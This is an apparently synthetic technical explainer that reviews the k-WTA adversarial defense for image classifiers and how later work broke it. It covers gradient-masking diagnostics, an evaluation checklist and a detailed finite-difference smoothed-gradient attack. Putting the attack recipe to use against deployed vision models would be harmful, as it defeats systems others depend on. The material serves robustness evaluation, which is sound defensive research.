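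k-WTA had higher clean and robust accuracy than LWTA on every architecture, and Xiao and colleagues concluded that it was the better defense. With adversarial training, however, the last column is about the same for both. k-WTA's lead there comes from classifying more unmodified images correctly, and the attacks were no less successful against those images. With ordinary training k-WTA did resist the attacks better. On ResNet-18 it kept 13.1%, compared with 3.7% for LWTA, a gap much too large for clean accuracy to explain.

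The earlier version contained higher figures for the larger networks. Under the strongest white-box attack, k-WTA networks with adversarial training and γ between 0.08 and 0.1 had accuracies of 52.4% for ResNet-18, 65.1% for DenseNet-121 and 56.8% for the Wide ResNet. Xiao and colleagues cited the wider networks' advantage as support for Theorem 1, which says that jumps lie closer together in wider layers. The three architectures are within 2 points of each other in the published results, so most of that support has disappeared.

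PGD took 20 steps in the earlier version and 40 in the published one, which may explain part of the drop. But the k-WTA networks had also changed, since the Wide ResNet's clean accuracy rose from 73.8% to 78.9%. The matching ReLU network's robust accuracy was 43.1% in both versions.

The earlier version also gave results for smaller perturbations. When the attacker could change each pixel by only one level out of 255, a k-WTA Wide ResNet with ordinary training kept 74.6% accuracy, not far below the 80.0% of an adversarially trained ReLU network. This result was the basis for a claim that k-WTA could rival adversarial training without the extra computation. Xiao and colleagues said adversarial training takes 10 to 20 times as much computation as ordinary training. At the usual limit of 8 levels, the k-WTA network kept 22.5% accuracy, compared with 43.1% for the ReLU network.

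The peak in robust accuracy near γ = 0.1 comes from a separate test on all three architectures. Xiao and colleagues started from γ = 0.2, lowered it gradually, and ran a 20-step PGD attack at each value. The published paper gives the perturbation limit for this test as 0.31, presumably a misprint for 0.031, since the earlier version gives it as 8 pixel levels out of 255. Choosing γ by this test favors the value at which a short PGD attack fails most often, which may not be the value at which adversarial examples are rarest.

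### Transfer between networks

Athalye and colleagues had listed black-box attacks that beat white-box ones as a sign of gradient masking, and Xiao and colleagues checked for it. They trained ResNet-18 networks of four kinds on CIFAR-10, generated adversarial examples on one network, and tested another network on them. Each entry is the accuracy of the target network on the source network's examples, with γ = 0.1 for k-WTA and "AT" for adversarial training:

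| Source | Target: ReLU | Target: k-WTA | Target: ReLU (AT) | Target: k-WTA (AT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4.8% | 61.2% | 62.7% | 79.2% |
| k-WTA | 75.5% | 71.2% | 80.9% | 78.6% |
| ReLU (AT) | 59.4% | 67.8% | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| k-WTA (AT) | 84.7% | 86.4% | 78.6% | 67.2% |

Where source and target are of the same kind, they are two copies trained from different random starting weights.

Adversarial examples transferred poorly between ReLU and k-WTA networks. Examples made on the ordinary ReLU network left a second copy of that network with 4.8% accuracy but the k-WTA network with 61.2%. Examples made on the k-WTA network left the ReLU network with 75.5%. Xiao and colleagues described the adversarial examples of the two kinds of network as in a sense "disjoint". They also observed that no transfer attack brought the k-WTA networks below the 13.1% and 50.7% accuracy that white-box attacks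 had reached, and concluded that the warning sign was absent.

"Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All" treats an independently trained copy of the target as the source of the strongest possible black-box attack. For the ordinary k-WTA network, however, the ReLU network was a better source in the table. Its examples reduced the k-WTA network's accuracy to 61.2%, while those from the k-WTA copy reduced it only to 71.2%. A white-box attack can reduce a k-WTA network's accuracy to 13.1%, yet examples made on one copy mostly fail on the other, possibly because they exploit jumps particular to the copy they came from. Whatever the reason, the white-box attacks could easily beat a transfer attack this weak.

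The earlier version contained an exception. On an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 with k-WTA, the best white-box attack left 65.1% accuracy, while examples transferred from an adversarially trained ReLU ResNet-18 left only 58.3%. Xiao and colleagues pointed this out, cited the 2018 study, and said it was not a general phenomenon. In the published paper, they wrote that they had not observed this behavior in k-WTA networks. Its DenseNet-121 results are new, but they cover only the four white-box attacks, so they don't show whether a transfer attack would still have done better.

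### Attacks and noise that need no gradient

Two further tests appear only in the earlier version. One used Boundary Attack++, a successor to the Boundary Attack that needs fewer queries, with up to 1,000 queries for each of 1,000 images. With ordinary training, accuracy under attack was 19.7% for the ReLU network and 66.2% for a k-WTA network with γ = 0.08. With adversarial training, the ReLU network was more accurate, at 73.3% compared with 67.7% for k-WTA. Xiao and colleagues attributed this mainly to the k-WTA network's lower clean accuracy.

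The 66.2% is weak evidence of robustness. PGD had already cut the accuracy of the same type of k-WTA network to 17.7%, and that of the undefended ReLU network to zero. The attack that produced the 66.2% left a fifth of the images correctly classified even on the undefended network, so it probably had too few queries to finish.

The other test used 1,000 samples of random noise per image and found no adversarial examples for either kind of network. Athalye and colleagues had suggested 100,000 or more samples.

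In the published paper, Xiao and colleagues also measured accuracy under random, non-adversarial changes to the images: noise, small shifts and rotations, and altered colors. k-WTA and ReLU differed most clearly under noise. With ordinary training, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced accuracy from 92.9% to 27.0% for ReLU and from 89.3% to 50.9% for k-WTA (γ = 0.1). They conjectured that k-WTA's jumps act like noise added to the training images, so the network learns to tolerate it.

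The test uses no gradient, so gradient masking can't inflate these figures and the gain is probably real. The adversarially trained networks didn't show the same gain. Under the same noise, ReLU had 73.9% accuracy and k-WTA had 69.8%. Tolerating random noise is much easier than resisting an attacker. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, or about 13 pixel levels, the ordinary ReLU network still classified 69.7% of images correctly, but white-box attacks reduced its accuracy to zero with changes of at most 8 levels.

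### The loss surfaces

Finally, Xiao and colleagues plotted the loss around a test image to show why the gradient attacks performed poorly. They moved the image by up to 0.04 each way along two directions, one following the gradient and one random, and computed the loss on a 50-by-50 grid. The ReLU networks produced smooth surfaces, so an attacker could follow the gradient to higher loss. The k-WTA surfaces were jagged, and more so at smaller γ. Adversarial training narrowed the range of loss values without removing the spikes.

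"Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All" concludes that the gradient is hardly any use for finding adversarial examples on a spiky loss surface, and that this explains why k-WTA networks resist gradient-based attacks. Its plots of the loss surface are good evidence that a single gradient is a poor guide, but they don't show that adversarial examples are rare, since some of the spikes may be adversarial examples themselves.

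## Signs that the attacks had failed, and how to confirm them

Tramèr and colleagues found several reasons to doubt the original attacks just from reading how Xiao and colleagues had run them.

### Doubts from the published settings

The original PGD attack took 40 steps and MIM took 20. With steps of 0.003 and a limit of 0.031, a pixel value can reach the limit in 11 steps if the gradient's sign stays the same. If the sign is instead right 55% of the time and wrong 45%, average progress is only 0.0003 per step, and reaching the limit takes about 100 steps. A 40-step attack would stop less than halfway, and the model would appear robust.

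Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks at this limit generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, each of one pixel level, and that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. They suggest doubling the number of steps to check whether accuracy falls further. Xiao and colleagues published no such check.

They also ran each attack only once per image. PGD begins at a random point, and on a jagged loss surface, different starting points can give very different results. If one run has a 10% chance of finding an adversarial example, twenty independent runs have an 88% chance. According to Tramèr and colleagues, repeats can often reduce accuracy by 10% or more. k-WTA's advantage over ReLU with adversarial training was only 7 points, although repeats would presumably have lowered the ReLU figure somewhat too.

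C&W and DeepFool, two of the four white-box attacks, also minimize the wrong quantity. They look for the change with the smallest Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, while the threat model caps the largest change to any pixel value at 8 levels. The two measures can rank changes in opposite orders. Changing one pixel value by 100 levels gives a length of 100, while changing all 3,072 values by 8 levels gives a length of 443. Minimizing length favors the single large change, which exceeds the cap and counts as a failed attack.

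C&W and DeepFool are built for a different measure of perturbation size, so they should leave much higher accuracy than PGD does. They did on the adversarially trained k-WTA network, at 64.4% and 70.4% compared with 51.4% for PGD, so those two figures are weak evidence of robustness. On the matching ReLU network, both were about level with PGD, and C&W left lower accuracy (43.6% compared with 46.3%). C&W should not have beaten PGD there, so PGD was probably weaker than it could have been, even on a network with useful gradients.

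PGD and MIM produced every worst-case figure for k-WTA on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Both attacks take small steps along the sign of a gradient, and Carlini and colleagues warn that running several nearly identical attacks adds little.

They also recommend counting an image as robust only if none of the attacks breaks it. Xiao and colleagues instead reported accuracy under the single most successful attack. The two measures can differ a lot when attacks succeed by luck, because each attack then breaks different images. If the four white-box attacks had succeeded independently, the adversarially trained k-WTA network's accuracy under the recommended measure would have been about 24%, not 50.7%. Attacks tend to break the same images, though, so the correct figure was probably between the two.

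The published paper also has no plot of accuracy against perturbation size. Such a plot would have let readers check whether accuracy leveled off above zero or failed to fall as the perturbation limit grew, which are two of the 2018 study's warning signs.

Tramèr and colleagues were most concerned that the paper included no score-based or decision-based attacks, which don't depend on the gradient that k-WTA disrupts. The earlier version's test with Boundary Attack++ doesn't make up for this, because it stopped at 1,000 queries per image. Carlini and colleagues write that it is not unusual for black-box attacks to need more than 100,000 queries.

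### Why the transfer test could not settle it

Xiao and colleagues' best evidence against gradient masking was that, in the published results, white-box attacks always fooled the target more often than transferred examples did, even examples from an independently trained copy of it. They had some reason to trust this test, since examples transferred between two ordinary ReLU networks had cut accuracy to 4.8%.

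But the success of a transfer attack depends on how closely the source network resembles the target, and sharing an architecture doesn't guarantee a close resemblance. Tramèr and colleagues explain that networks trained from different random starting weights can have very different internal representations, so transferred examples often need much larger changes to succeed. The problem is probably worse for k-WTA, because an example that relies on one network's jumps is unlikely to cause similar jumps in another.

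The examples also came from a gradient attack on a k-WTA network. If masking weakens the attack on the target, it also weakens the attack on the copy. The test therefore compared a weakened white-box attack with a transferred version of the same attack, and the transferred version did worse, as expected.

Tramèr and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. The transfer between ReLU networks, which left 4.8% accuracy, is an exception. For the k-WTA network with ordinary training, the warning sign would have appeared only if transferred examples had pushed accuracy below 13.1%, which was very unlikely whether or not the network masked its gradients. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of nine defenses under black-box attack, also calls the k-WTA transfer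 test weak, and notes that Xiao and colleagues did not consider an attacker who has the full training data and can query the defended network.

This test can give reason to suspect that the white-box attacks failed, but it is too weak to rule that out. In the earlier version, transferred examples beat the white-box attacks in one case, DenseNet-121, which deserved more weight than all the cases in which they didn't.

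Transfer attacks can be strong when the source model is nearly identical to the target but easier to attack. Tramèr and colleagues suggest trying a less sparse k-WTA network as the source, since its output fluctuates less, but leave this as an exercise.

### Running PGD for 400 steps

Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40 on the γ = 0.1 networks that Xiao and colleagues had released. If the original attack had only been too short, the loss should have kept moving in the attacker's favor and eventually leveled off. Instead, it fluctuated heavily, with no reliable progress on average. The attack did find adversarial examples, but seemingly by chance.

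This rules out simply adding more steps to the attack. Extra steps help when each one makes a little progress, and these steps made no consistent progress. The result also counts against the idea that k-WTA had made adversarial examples rare, because an attack that moves mostly at random is unlikely to find rare ones. The gradient probably still carried some information, since trying 1,000 samples of random noise per image had found no adversarial examples in the earlier version.

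Xiao and colleagues had published a similar plot, showing the ten class scores of a k-WTA network during a 100-step PGD attack. They found that the scores jumped abruptly, while a ReLU network's scores changed smoothly, and took the jumps as a sign that the defense was working well. But the same plot would appear if adversarial examples were plentiful and PGD couldn't find them.

### Plateaus and sudden flips

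Tramèr and colleagues found why the attacks had failed when they plotted the correct class's lead over the other classes as the input moved in a random direction. The plot had plateaus and jumps, all within a 0.1% change in the input.

If that 0.1% is a share of the full pixel range, the plot covers a distance of about a quarter of one pixel level. A single step of the original PGD attack would be three times that distance, and the largest perturbation the attacker is allowed would be about thirty times it.

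The gradient describes only the slight slope of one plateau, but a full step crosses many plateaus, so the gradient can point the wrong way. Suppose that, as the attacker moves right, the lead rises by 0.05 over each plateau, each plateau is 0.001 wide, and the lead drops by 1 at every edge. Based on the gradient, a step of 0.003 to the right should raise the lead by 0.15. But the step crosses three edges, so the lead falls by 2.85. An attacker trying to lower the lead would follow the gradient left when they should move right. PGD makes this worse by keeping only the gradient's sign, so even a negligible slope produces a full-size step.

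Randomness can also make a loss surface jagged. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* plots a similarly spiky surface for a defense that randomly alters its input. Fixing the random choices made that surface much smoother. k-WTA uses no randomness when it classifies an image, so an attacker can't smooth its loss surface this way. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the attack should instead estimate how the loss changes over a larger distance.

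*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) later tested more directly whether k-WTA makes adversarial examples rarer or only harder to find. It compared PGD, run with 1, 10 and 20 repeats, with a grid search over a subspace around each image. PGD found nearly every vulnerable image that the grid search found on an undefended network, but it missed vulnerable images that the grid search found on a k-WTA network. The study concludes that k-WTA does not reduce the prevalence of adversarial examples. A grid search can cover only a tiny part of a 3,072-dimensional space, so it can't count all the adversarial examples, but every image that it breaks and PGD doesn't is a proven failure of PGD.

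### Automatic indicators of attack failure

Tramèr and colleagues diagnosed k-WTA by hand. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this kind of diagnosis into six automatic checks, and k-WTA was one of their test cases. They attacked a k-WTA network on 100 CIFAR-10 images using 50 steps of PGD with the original step size and limit, then repaired the attack and ran it again. Three of the checks use only ten images, to save time. The results were:

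| Indicator | When it fires | Original-style PGD | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | No | No |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | 10 of 10 images | No |
| Silent success | The attack reaches an adversarial example but returns a later, unsuccessful image | 23% of images | No |
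| Incomplete optimization | The best loss so far is still improving noticeably over the last ten steps | 11% | 6% |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a substitute network but not the target | No | No |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | 4 of 10 images | 2 of 10 images |
| **Accuracy under attack** | | **67%** | **9%** |

The first indicator was absent, although Xiao and colleagues had described the gradient as undefined. Backpropagation returned a nonzero gradient for every image tested, as expected if the gradient is undefined only at the edges of plateaus.

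The instability indicator flags k-WTA most clearly. It compares the loss at an image with the loss at 100 random nearby points, where no pixel value differs by more than about a quarter of a level. The average difference was 41% on the k-WTA network, 2% on an ordinary network and 0.06% on an adversarially trained one. Pintor and colleagues set the threshold at 10%, but any threshold from 10% to 30% would have caught every unstable case they tested. The check takes little compute because it doesn't require running an attack.

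Silent success is a programming error that makes an attack return the last image it reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the network. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries, including Foolbox, which Xiao and colleagues used. The error hardly matters on a smooth loss surface, where an attack that has succeeded usually keeps succeeding, but on a k-WTA network the next step can easily land on a plateau where the network is right again. Returning the successful images would, by itself, have lowered the 67% to about 44%. It is unclear how much the error affected the original results, because Pintor and colleagues examined a later version of Foolbox, though they thought earlier versions most likely had the same problem.

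The unlimited attack's failure on four of ten images is hard to explain except as a fault in the attack. But Pintor and colleagues saw the same sign when they used a more automated version of PGD to attack six other published defenses, all with some reputation for robustness. The sign shows that the reported accuracy is unreliable, but not how far it would fall under a better attack.

The repaired attack returned the best image it found, took more steps, and averaged the gradient over 2,000 noisy copies of the image at each step, much like Tramèr and colleagues' attack. Two indicators still fired, so even 9% is probably too high.

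These percentages are rough, since with 100 images the sampling error on the 67% is about 5 points. The 67% is also well above the 51.4% accuracy under PGD of Xiao and colleagues' adversarially trained network, so the test was not an exact copy of the original. Neither point matters much next to a 58-point fall in accuracy. Pintor and colleagues also ran their checks on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, neither of which masks its gradients. No indicator fired on either network, and their accuracies under PGD were 0% and 48% respectively.

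### Testing the attack itself

An attack can also fail for a reason that no indicator covers. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a test for such failures that plants adversarial examples. For each test image, the tester replaces the defended network's last layer with a new one trained to separate two classes. The new layer puts the image and most points around it in one class, and some points within the allowed distance in the other, so an adversarial example certainly exists and a competent attack should find it. The tester also tries random search, to make sure the planted examples aren't so easy to find that any attack would pass.

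The original attack passed this test only 60% of the time on the ensemble defense with the spiky loss surface. Because it missed four in ten adversarial examples known to exist, its results can't show that the network has few of them.

Successful attacks need checking too. The first published attack on that ensemble defense had a bug that allowed changes up to ten times the limit, so its results had to be corrected. The corrected version saved every adversarial example to disk, and a separate script tested each one against the original defense.

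### A checklist

Passing a set of tests doesn't prove that a defense is sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers had come to treat the absence of the five symptoms from the 2018 study as proof that a defense does not mask its gradients. It presents a counterexample, a defense that adds random noise inside the network. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* adds that most such tests give a yes-or-no answer, although masking is a matter of degree. Carlini and colleagues say that some ineffective defenses would probably satisfy every item on their own, much longer checklist.

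With those limits in mind, the tests are most useful in roughly this order, starting with the ones that take the least work:

1. Read the attack settings. Check that each attack minimizes or limits the same distance measure as the threat model, and look at the number of steps and restarts. A mismatch means that the reported accuracy is likely to be too high, though not by how much.
2. Run the same attack code on the undefended network. Accuracy should fall to about zero. If it doesn't, the code or its settings are at fault, and results on the defended network mean nothing yet.
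3. Compare the loss at an image with the loss at points extremely close to it, and plot it along a random direction. A smooth curve means that the gradient is probably usable. Jumps mean that the attack has to average over many nearby points. If the gradient is zero or can't be computed, the attack needs a differentiable substitute for the layer responsible.
4. Double the number of steps and add restarts until accuracy stops falling. If accuracy keeps falling, the attack has not converged. If the loss fluctuates without making progress, as it did with k-WTA, more steps won't be enough.
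5. Check every image along the attack's path, and not only the last one. Any extra adversarial examples are free improvements to the attack.
6. Raise the perturbation limit until the attacker can change the image into anything. Accuracy that stays above zero, or rises along the way, shows that the attack is failing.
7. Run a score-based attack, a decision-based attack and a large random search, and compare the results image by image. If any of them breaks an image that the gradient attack did not, the gradient attack has room for improvement, and many such images are strong evidence of masking. If none of them does, check that they had enough queries before taking comfort from it.
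8. Plant adversarial examples and see whether the attack finds them. If it misses some, it is too weak to support the claim. If it finds them all, it has passed a minimum standard and could still miss harder ones.
9. Save the adversarial examples and confirm with separate code that each one is within the limit and still fools the complete defense. Any that fail this check don't count against the defense.

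## Estimating a gradient across the jumps

Backpropagation on a k-WTA network returns the slope of a single plateau, but one PGD step crosses many plateaus. Tramèr and colleagues therefore stopped using that gradient and chose each step by measuring how the loss changes over distances about as large as the perturbation limit.

### The attack step by step

For each image, the attack works as follows:

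1. Draw a random perturbation δ. Each of its 3,072 entries is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 8/255, or 8 pixel levels.
2. Run the network on $x + \delta$ and on $x - \delta$, and record the loss for each.
3. Subtract the second loss from the first and multiply δ by the difference. The result points along δ if the loss is higher on that side and away from δ if it is lower. The larger the difference, the longer the vector.
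4. Do this for 10,000 draws of δ, which takes 20,000 runs of the network, and add up the vectors.
5. Move every pixel value one step according to the sign of its entry in the sum, then clip any value that has gone more than 8 levels from the original.
6. Start again from the new image, 100 times in all.

The last two steps are ordinary PGD except for the source of the direction. About a third of the entries in each δ are larger than 8 levels, so the noisy copies exceed the attacker's limit. This is allowed because the limit applies only to the image the attacker finally submits.

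Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 models released by Xiao and colleagues, at γ = 0.1, the setting with the strongest reported results. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% with ordinary training and from about 50% to 0.16% with adversarial training, far below what adversarial training achieves with ReLU. The 0.16% figure implies a test on more than 600 images, since one correct classification out of 600 would round to 0.17%. Tramèr and colleagues didn't attack the SVHN or MNIST networks or the larger architectures.

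The attack needs two million evaluations per image (100 steps of 20,000 each), whereas the original PGD attack needed 40 forward and 40 backward passes. If a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, the new attack takes roughly 17,000 times as much as the original. On a GPU that classifies 20,000 small images per second (an assumed speed), that is 100 seconds per image, or about 12 days for the full test set of 10,000. This is still practical for someone testing a defense, because the work splits easily across machines and the attack on an image can stop as soon as the network misclassifies it.

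The attack also uses little of a white-box attacker's knowledge. Its loss depends only on the probability that the network gives to the true label, so the attack doesn't use the weights. Anyone who could query the network two million times per image and read its probabilities could run it, although a company hosting the network would probably notice that many queries.

### Why the average is smooth when the loss jumps

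The attack follows the gradient of the smoothed loss, which is the average loss over random perturbations of the image:

$$L_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(x+\delta)\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

(The true label is fixed, so $L(x)$ here is short for $L(x, y)$.) To see that this has a gradient, write the average as an integral over the noisy images $z = x + \delta$, where $p$ is the density of the noise:

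$$L_\sigma(x) = \int L(z)\, p(z - x)\, dz.$$

The image $x$ now appears only inside $p$, which is perfectly smooth. Moving $x$ changes how much weight each $z$ gets, but not the value of $L(z)$, so it makes no difference whether $L$ jumps. For Gaussian noise, the gradient of $p(z-x)$ with respect to $x$ is $p(z-x)\,(z-x)/\sigma^2$. Substituting δ back in gives

$$\nabla L_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\, L(x+\delta)\big].$$

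The right-hand side contains no derivative of the loss, only its values.

An attacker could estimate this average from single draws, but the estimate would be very noisy. Suppose the loss is close to 5 everywhere near the image. Each draw then contributes about 5δ, which averages to zero eventually but swamps the small differences that matter. Opposite pairs solve this problem. Since δ and −δ are equally likely, the same gradient can be estimated from $M$ evaluations as

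$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{M\sigma^2} \sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \delta_j \big[L(x+\delta_j) - L(x-\delta_j)\big],$$

and the constant 5 cancels within each pair. This is the finite difference from the rounding example, taken along thousands of random directions. The factor in front makes no difference to the attack, because PGD keeps only the sign of each entry.

### Why averaging gradients can fail

For a function that jumps, the average of the gradients generally doesn't equal the gradient of the average. An attack therefore generally can't run backpropagation on each noisy copy and average the gradients, as Expectation over Transformation does for randomized defenses, because that method needs the two to be equal.

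Take a loss with one input,

$$L(x) = -0.1x + \mathbf{1}[x > 0],$$

which slopes gently downward but jumps up by 1 at zero. Its derivative is −0.1 on both sides of the jump, so an attacker at $x = 0$ who averages derivatives over any amount of noise gets −0.1 and moves left, where the loss is mostly lower. With σ = 1, the smoothed loss is $-0.1x + \Phi(x)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its slope at zero is

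$$-0.1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx +0.30,$$

and the attacker should move right.

Finite differences find the correct slope because the two points of each pair lie on opposite sides of the jump, so the difference between their losses includes it. For δ = 1, the two losses are 0.9 and 0.1, and the pair's estimate is (0.9 − 0.1) × 1 / 2 = 0.40. For δ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.225. The average over all draws is 0.30.

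The same thing happens in the four-unit k-WTA layer from the earlier worked example, which has values (3.00, 2.01, 2.00, 0.50) and k = 2. Add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each value. Units 2 and 3 now take turns as the second winner. The table gives the gradient of the output with respect to their two values, for both of the weights on unit 3 considered earlier:

| Weight on unit 3 | Method | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
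|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | One backpropagated gradient | 4 | 0 |
| | Average of backpropagated gradients | 2.1 | −1.9 |
| | Gradient of the smoothed output | 47 | −47 |
| +12 | One backpropagated gradient | 4 | 0 |
| | Average of backpropagated gradients | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| | Gradient of the smoothed output | −43 | 51 |

With a weight of −4, averaging gradients gets both signs right but underestimates the two units' importance by a factor of more than twenty. With a weight of +12, it gets unit 2's sign wrong. Raising unit 2 slightly increases the output while unit 2 is active, but it also makes unit 2 more likely to displace unit 3, which contributes three times as much. Only the smoothed gradient accounts for this displacement.

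Researchers who tune controllers by following gradients through a simulator face the same choice. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) shows that, under mild assumptions, the estimator based on function values is correct on average even when the function jumps, while the corresponding result for averaged gradients requires continuity. However, *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) notes that averaged gradients usually vary less from sample to sample, which is a good reason to prefer them when the function is continuous.

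Averaging gradients can still help on some badly behaved functions. *Augmenting differentiable physics with randomized smoothing* (2022) points out that it can help where the gradient is zero over a whole region, because some of the noisy copies land outside that region. On a k-WTA network, averaging would recover the typical slope between jumps. Whether following that slope helps the attacker depends on the network.

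### The printed formula

The distinction matters because Tramèr and colleagues describe one method and print the formula for the other. Their stated plan was to query the network directly and estimate the gradient from finite differences over a larger region. The formula that follows is, in the notation used here,

$$g(x) = \frac{2}{\sigma M} \sum_{j=0}^{M/2} \big[\nabla_x L(x+\delta_j) + \nabla_x L(x-\delta_j)\big],$$

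which averages backpropagated gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues almost certainly used finite differences. In the shorter version of their paper, published at NeurIPS, they write that they estimated smoothed gradients "via finite-differences" from 20,000 perturbations. In the longer version, they call the attack black-box, which would be an odd name for one that backpropagates through the network 20,000 times per step.

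The formula itself also looks like a finite-difference formula with an error in it. An average of gradients shouldn't be divided by σ. A finite-difference estimate should, if the noise is written as σ times a standard normal draw $u$:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma M} \sum_{j=1}^{M/2} u_j \big[L(x+\sigma u_j) - L(x-\sigma u_j)\big].$$

The accompanying text describes the noise as standard normal with a standard deviation of 8/255. A standard normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1, so the description probably mixes up $u$ and σ$u$. Replacing each gradient in the printed formula with a loss multiplied by $u$, and the plus sign with a minus, gives the correct estimator apart from a factor of 2 and one extra term in the sum.

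The software also fits this reading. Tramèr and colleagues used Foolbox for all of their k-WTA experiments, and Foolbox 2.3 includes a wrapper that replaces a model's gradients with estimates, so that standard attacks such as PGD can use them. SecML-Torch, a library of attack code, contains an adaptation of the k-WTA attack. Its tutorial, *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, describes the method as querying the model and taking finite differences, without computing the white-box gradient. The library's source code for *eot_gradient* matches this description. It draws opposite pairs of noise samples, subtracts their losses, multiplies by the noise and averages the results. Unlike the steps above, it first forces the noisy copies to respect the same constraints as the attack.

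This evidence is still indirect, and the code that Tramèr and colleagues released is the definitive record of what they ran. Anyone who implements the formula as printed will get a different attack, which needs more computation per sample and may miss the jumps.

### Why so many samples

The estimate has to get the signs of 3,072 entries mostly right, and each pair of evaluations yields just one number. A rough calculation shows what this takes. Suppose the loss near the image is a straight slope plus an unrelated random jump at each point, and that the entries of the true gradient follow a normal distribution. Let $r$ be the typical size of the jumps divided by the typical change in the slope part over one draw of noise. With $n$ pairs and $d$ pixel values, the share of signs that come out right is

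$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{n}{d\,(1 + r^2/2)}}.$$

| Evaluations per step | Correct signs, no jumps | Correct signs, jumps three times the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 57% | 53% |
| 2,000 | 67% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 84% | 71% |

Even without jumps, a few hundred evaluations give a poor estimate of the gradient's direction. With 20,000, the attack makes good progress on every step, even when the jumps are three times as large as the trend. Fewer samples can still work because each step uses fresh noise, so errors partly cancel across steps.

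The SecML-Torch tutorial uses 300 samples per step on an adversarially trained k-WTA network. On five images, Foolbox's version of PGD fooled the network on none, and a version that keeps the best image found along the way fooled it on two. The finite-difference attack fooled it on four, using 30,000 evaluations per image. Five images are far too few for a reliable accuracy figure, but the result suggests that many images need fewer than two million evaluations. Pintor and colleagues used 2,000 samples per step in their repaired attack. They describe it as averaging the loss over noisy copies, which fits either estimator.

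The noise has to be large because the trend grows with distance, while the jumps stay about the same size once the noise is wide enough to cross them. If σ were 100 times smaller and the jumps stayed the same size, $r$ would rise from 3 to 300, and 20,000 evaluations would get only 50.3% of the signs right. An attacker who estimated the gradient over tiny distances, as textbook finite differences do, would conclude that the network was robust.

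If the noise is too large, the smoothed loss averages over images quite unlike the original. A standard deviation of 8 levels is a natural compromise because it matches the largest change the attacker may make. With ordinary training, k-WTA's tolerance of random noise probably helps the attacker, because the losses on the noisy copies should still reflect what is in the image.

Changing one pixel value at a time would need only 6,144 evaluations per gradient, but it would fail on this network because each pixel value would get a single pair of measurements, and its effect on the trend is tiny compared with a jump. With random directions, each evaluation carries some information about every pixel value, and the jumps average out.

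### Why errors did not build up across layers

This attack approximates no layer, so it avoids the accumulating errors that Xiao and colleagues had counted on. Each of the 20,000 evaluations runs the real network, with every k-WTA layer choosing its winners as usual, so every recorded loss is exact. The attack does its smoothing outside the network, by averaging over inputs.

Two errors remain. The first is sampling error, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs at any depth. A deeper network can still require more samples for the same accuracy, because a swap in an early layer can set off more swaps later on and make the jumps larger, which increases $r$ in the formula above. The computation required was manageable for an 18-layer network.

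The second error is the gap between the smoothed loss and the real one. Raising the average loss around an image doesn't guarantee that the network gets that exact image wrong, since it might lie on a plateau where the answer is still right. This is a small obstacle, because once the average loss is high, most nearby points are probably misclassified, and the attacker needs only one within the perturbation limit. The jumps help here, since each further step lands on a new plateau and gives the attacker another chance.

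### A smooth approximation of k-WTA

Tramèr and colleagues left two questions as exercises, and both could lead to a much faster attack. The first is whether a smooth, differentiable approximation of k-WTA would let ordinary gradient descent succeed. If it did, 100 steps would take 100 forward and backward passes instead of two million evaluations, which is several thousand times less computation.

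Suitable approximations are available, because engineers want to train networks that contain a top-k operation. Sander, Puigcerver and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Differentiable and Sparse Top-k*, treat the choice of winners as an optimization problem. Give each of the $N$ values $y_i$ in a layer a gate $m_i$ between 0 and 1, require the gates to add up to k, and maximize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i y_i - t\,R(m).$$

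Without the penalty $R$, the best solution gives a gate of 1 to each of the k largest values and 0 to the rest, which is ordinary k-WTA. A suitable penalty discourages gates of exactly 1, so values near the cutoff split the remaining places, with gates between 0 and 1. The constant $t$ controls how far from the cutoff this splitting extends.

Different penalties give different operators. One based on entropy, which earlier researchers used, produces the S-shaped gates from the discussion of BPDA. Half the sum of the squared gates gives

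$$m_i = \min\big(1, \max(0, (y_i - \tau)/t)\big),$$

a ramp from 0 to 1 with a threshold τ that makes the gates add up to k. In the four-unit layer with a weight of −4 on unit 3 and $t$ = 0.1, the gates are 1, 0.55, 0.45 and 0, and the gradient of the output is about (1, 82, −82, 0). Unlike the S-shaped gates, the ramp has corners, where it isn't differentiable. Sander and colleagues remove them by raising the gates to the power 4/3 in the penalty instead of squaring them. The result is differentiable everywhere and still sets many gates to exactly zero.

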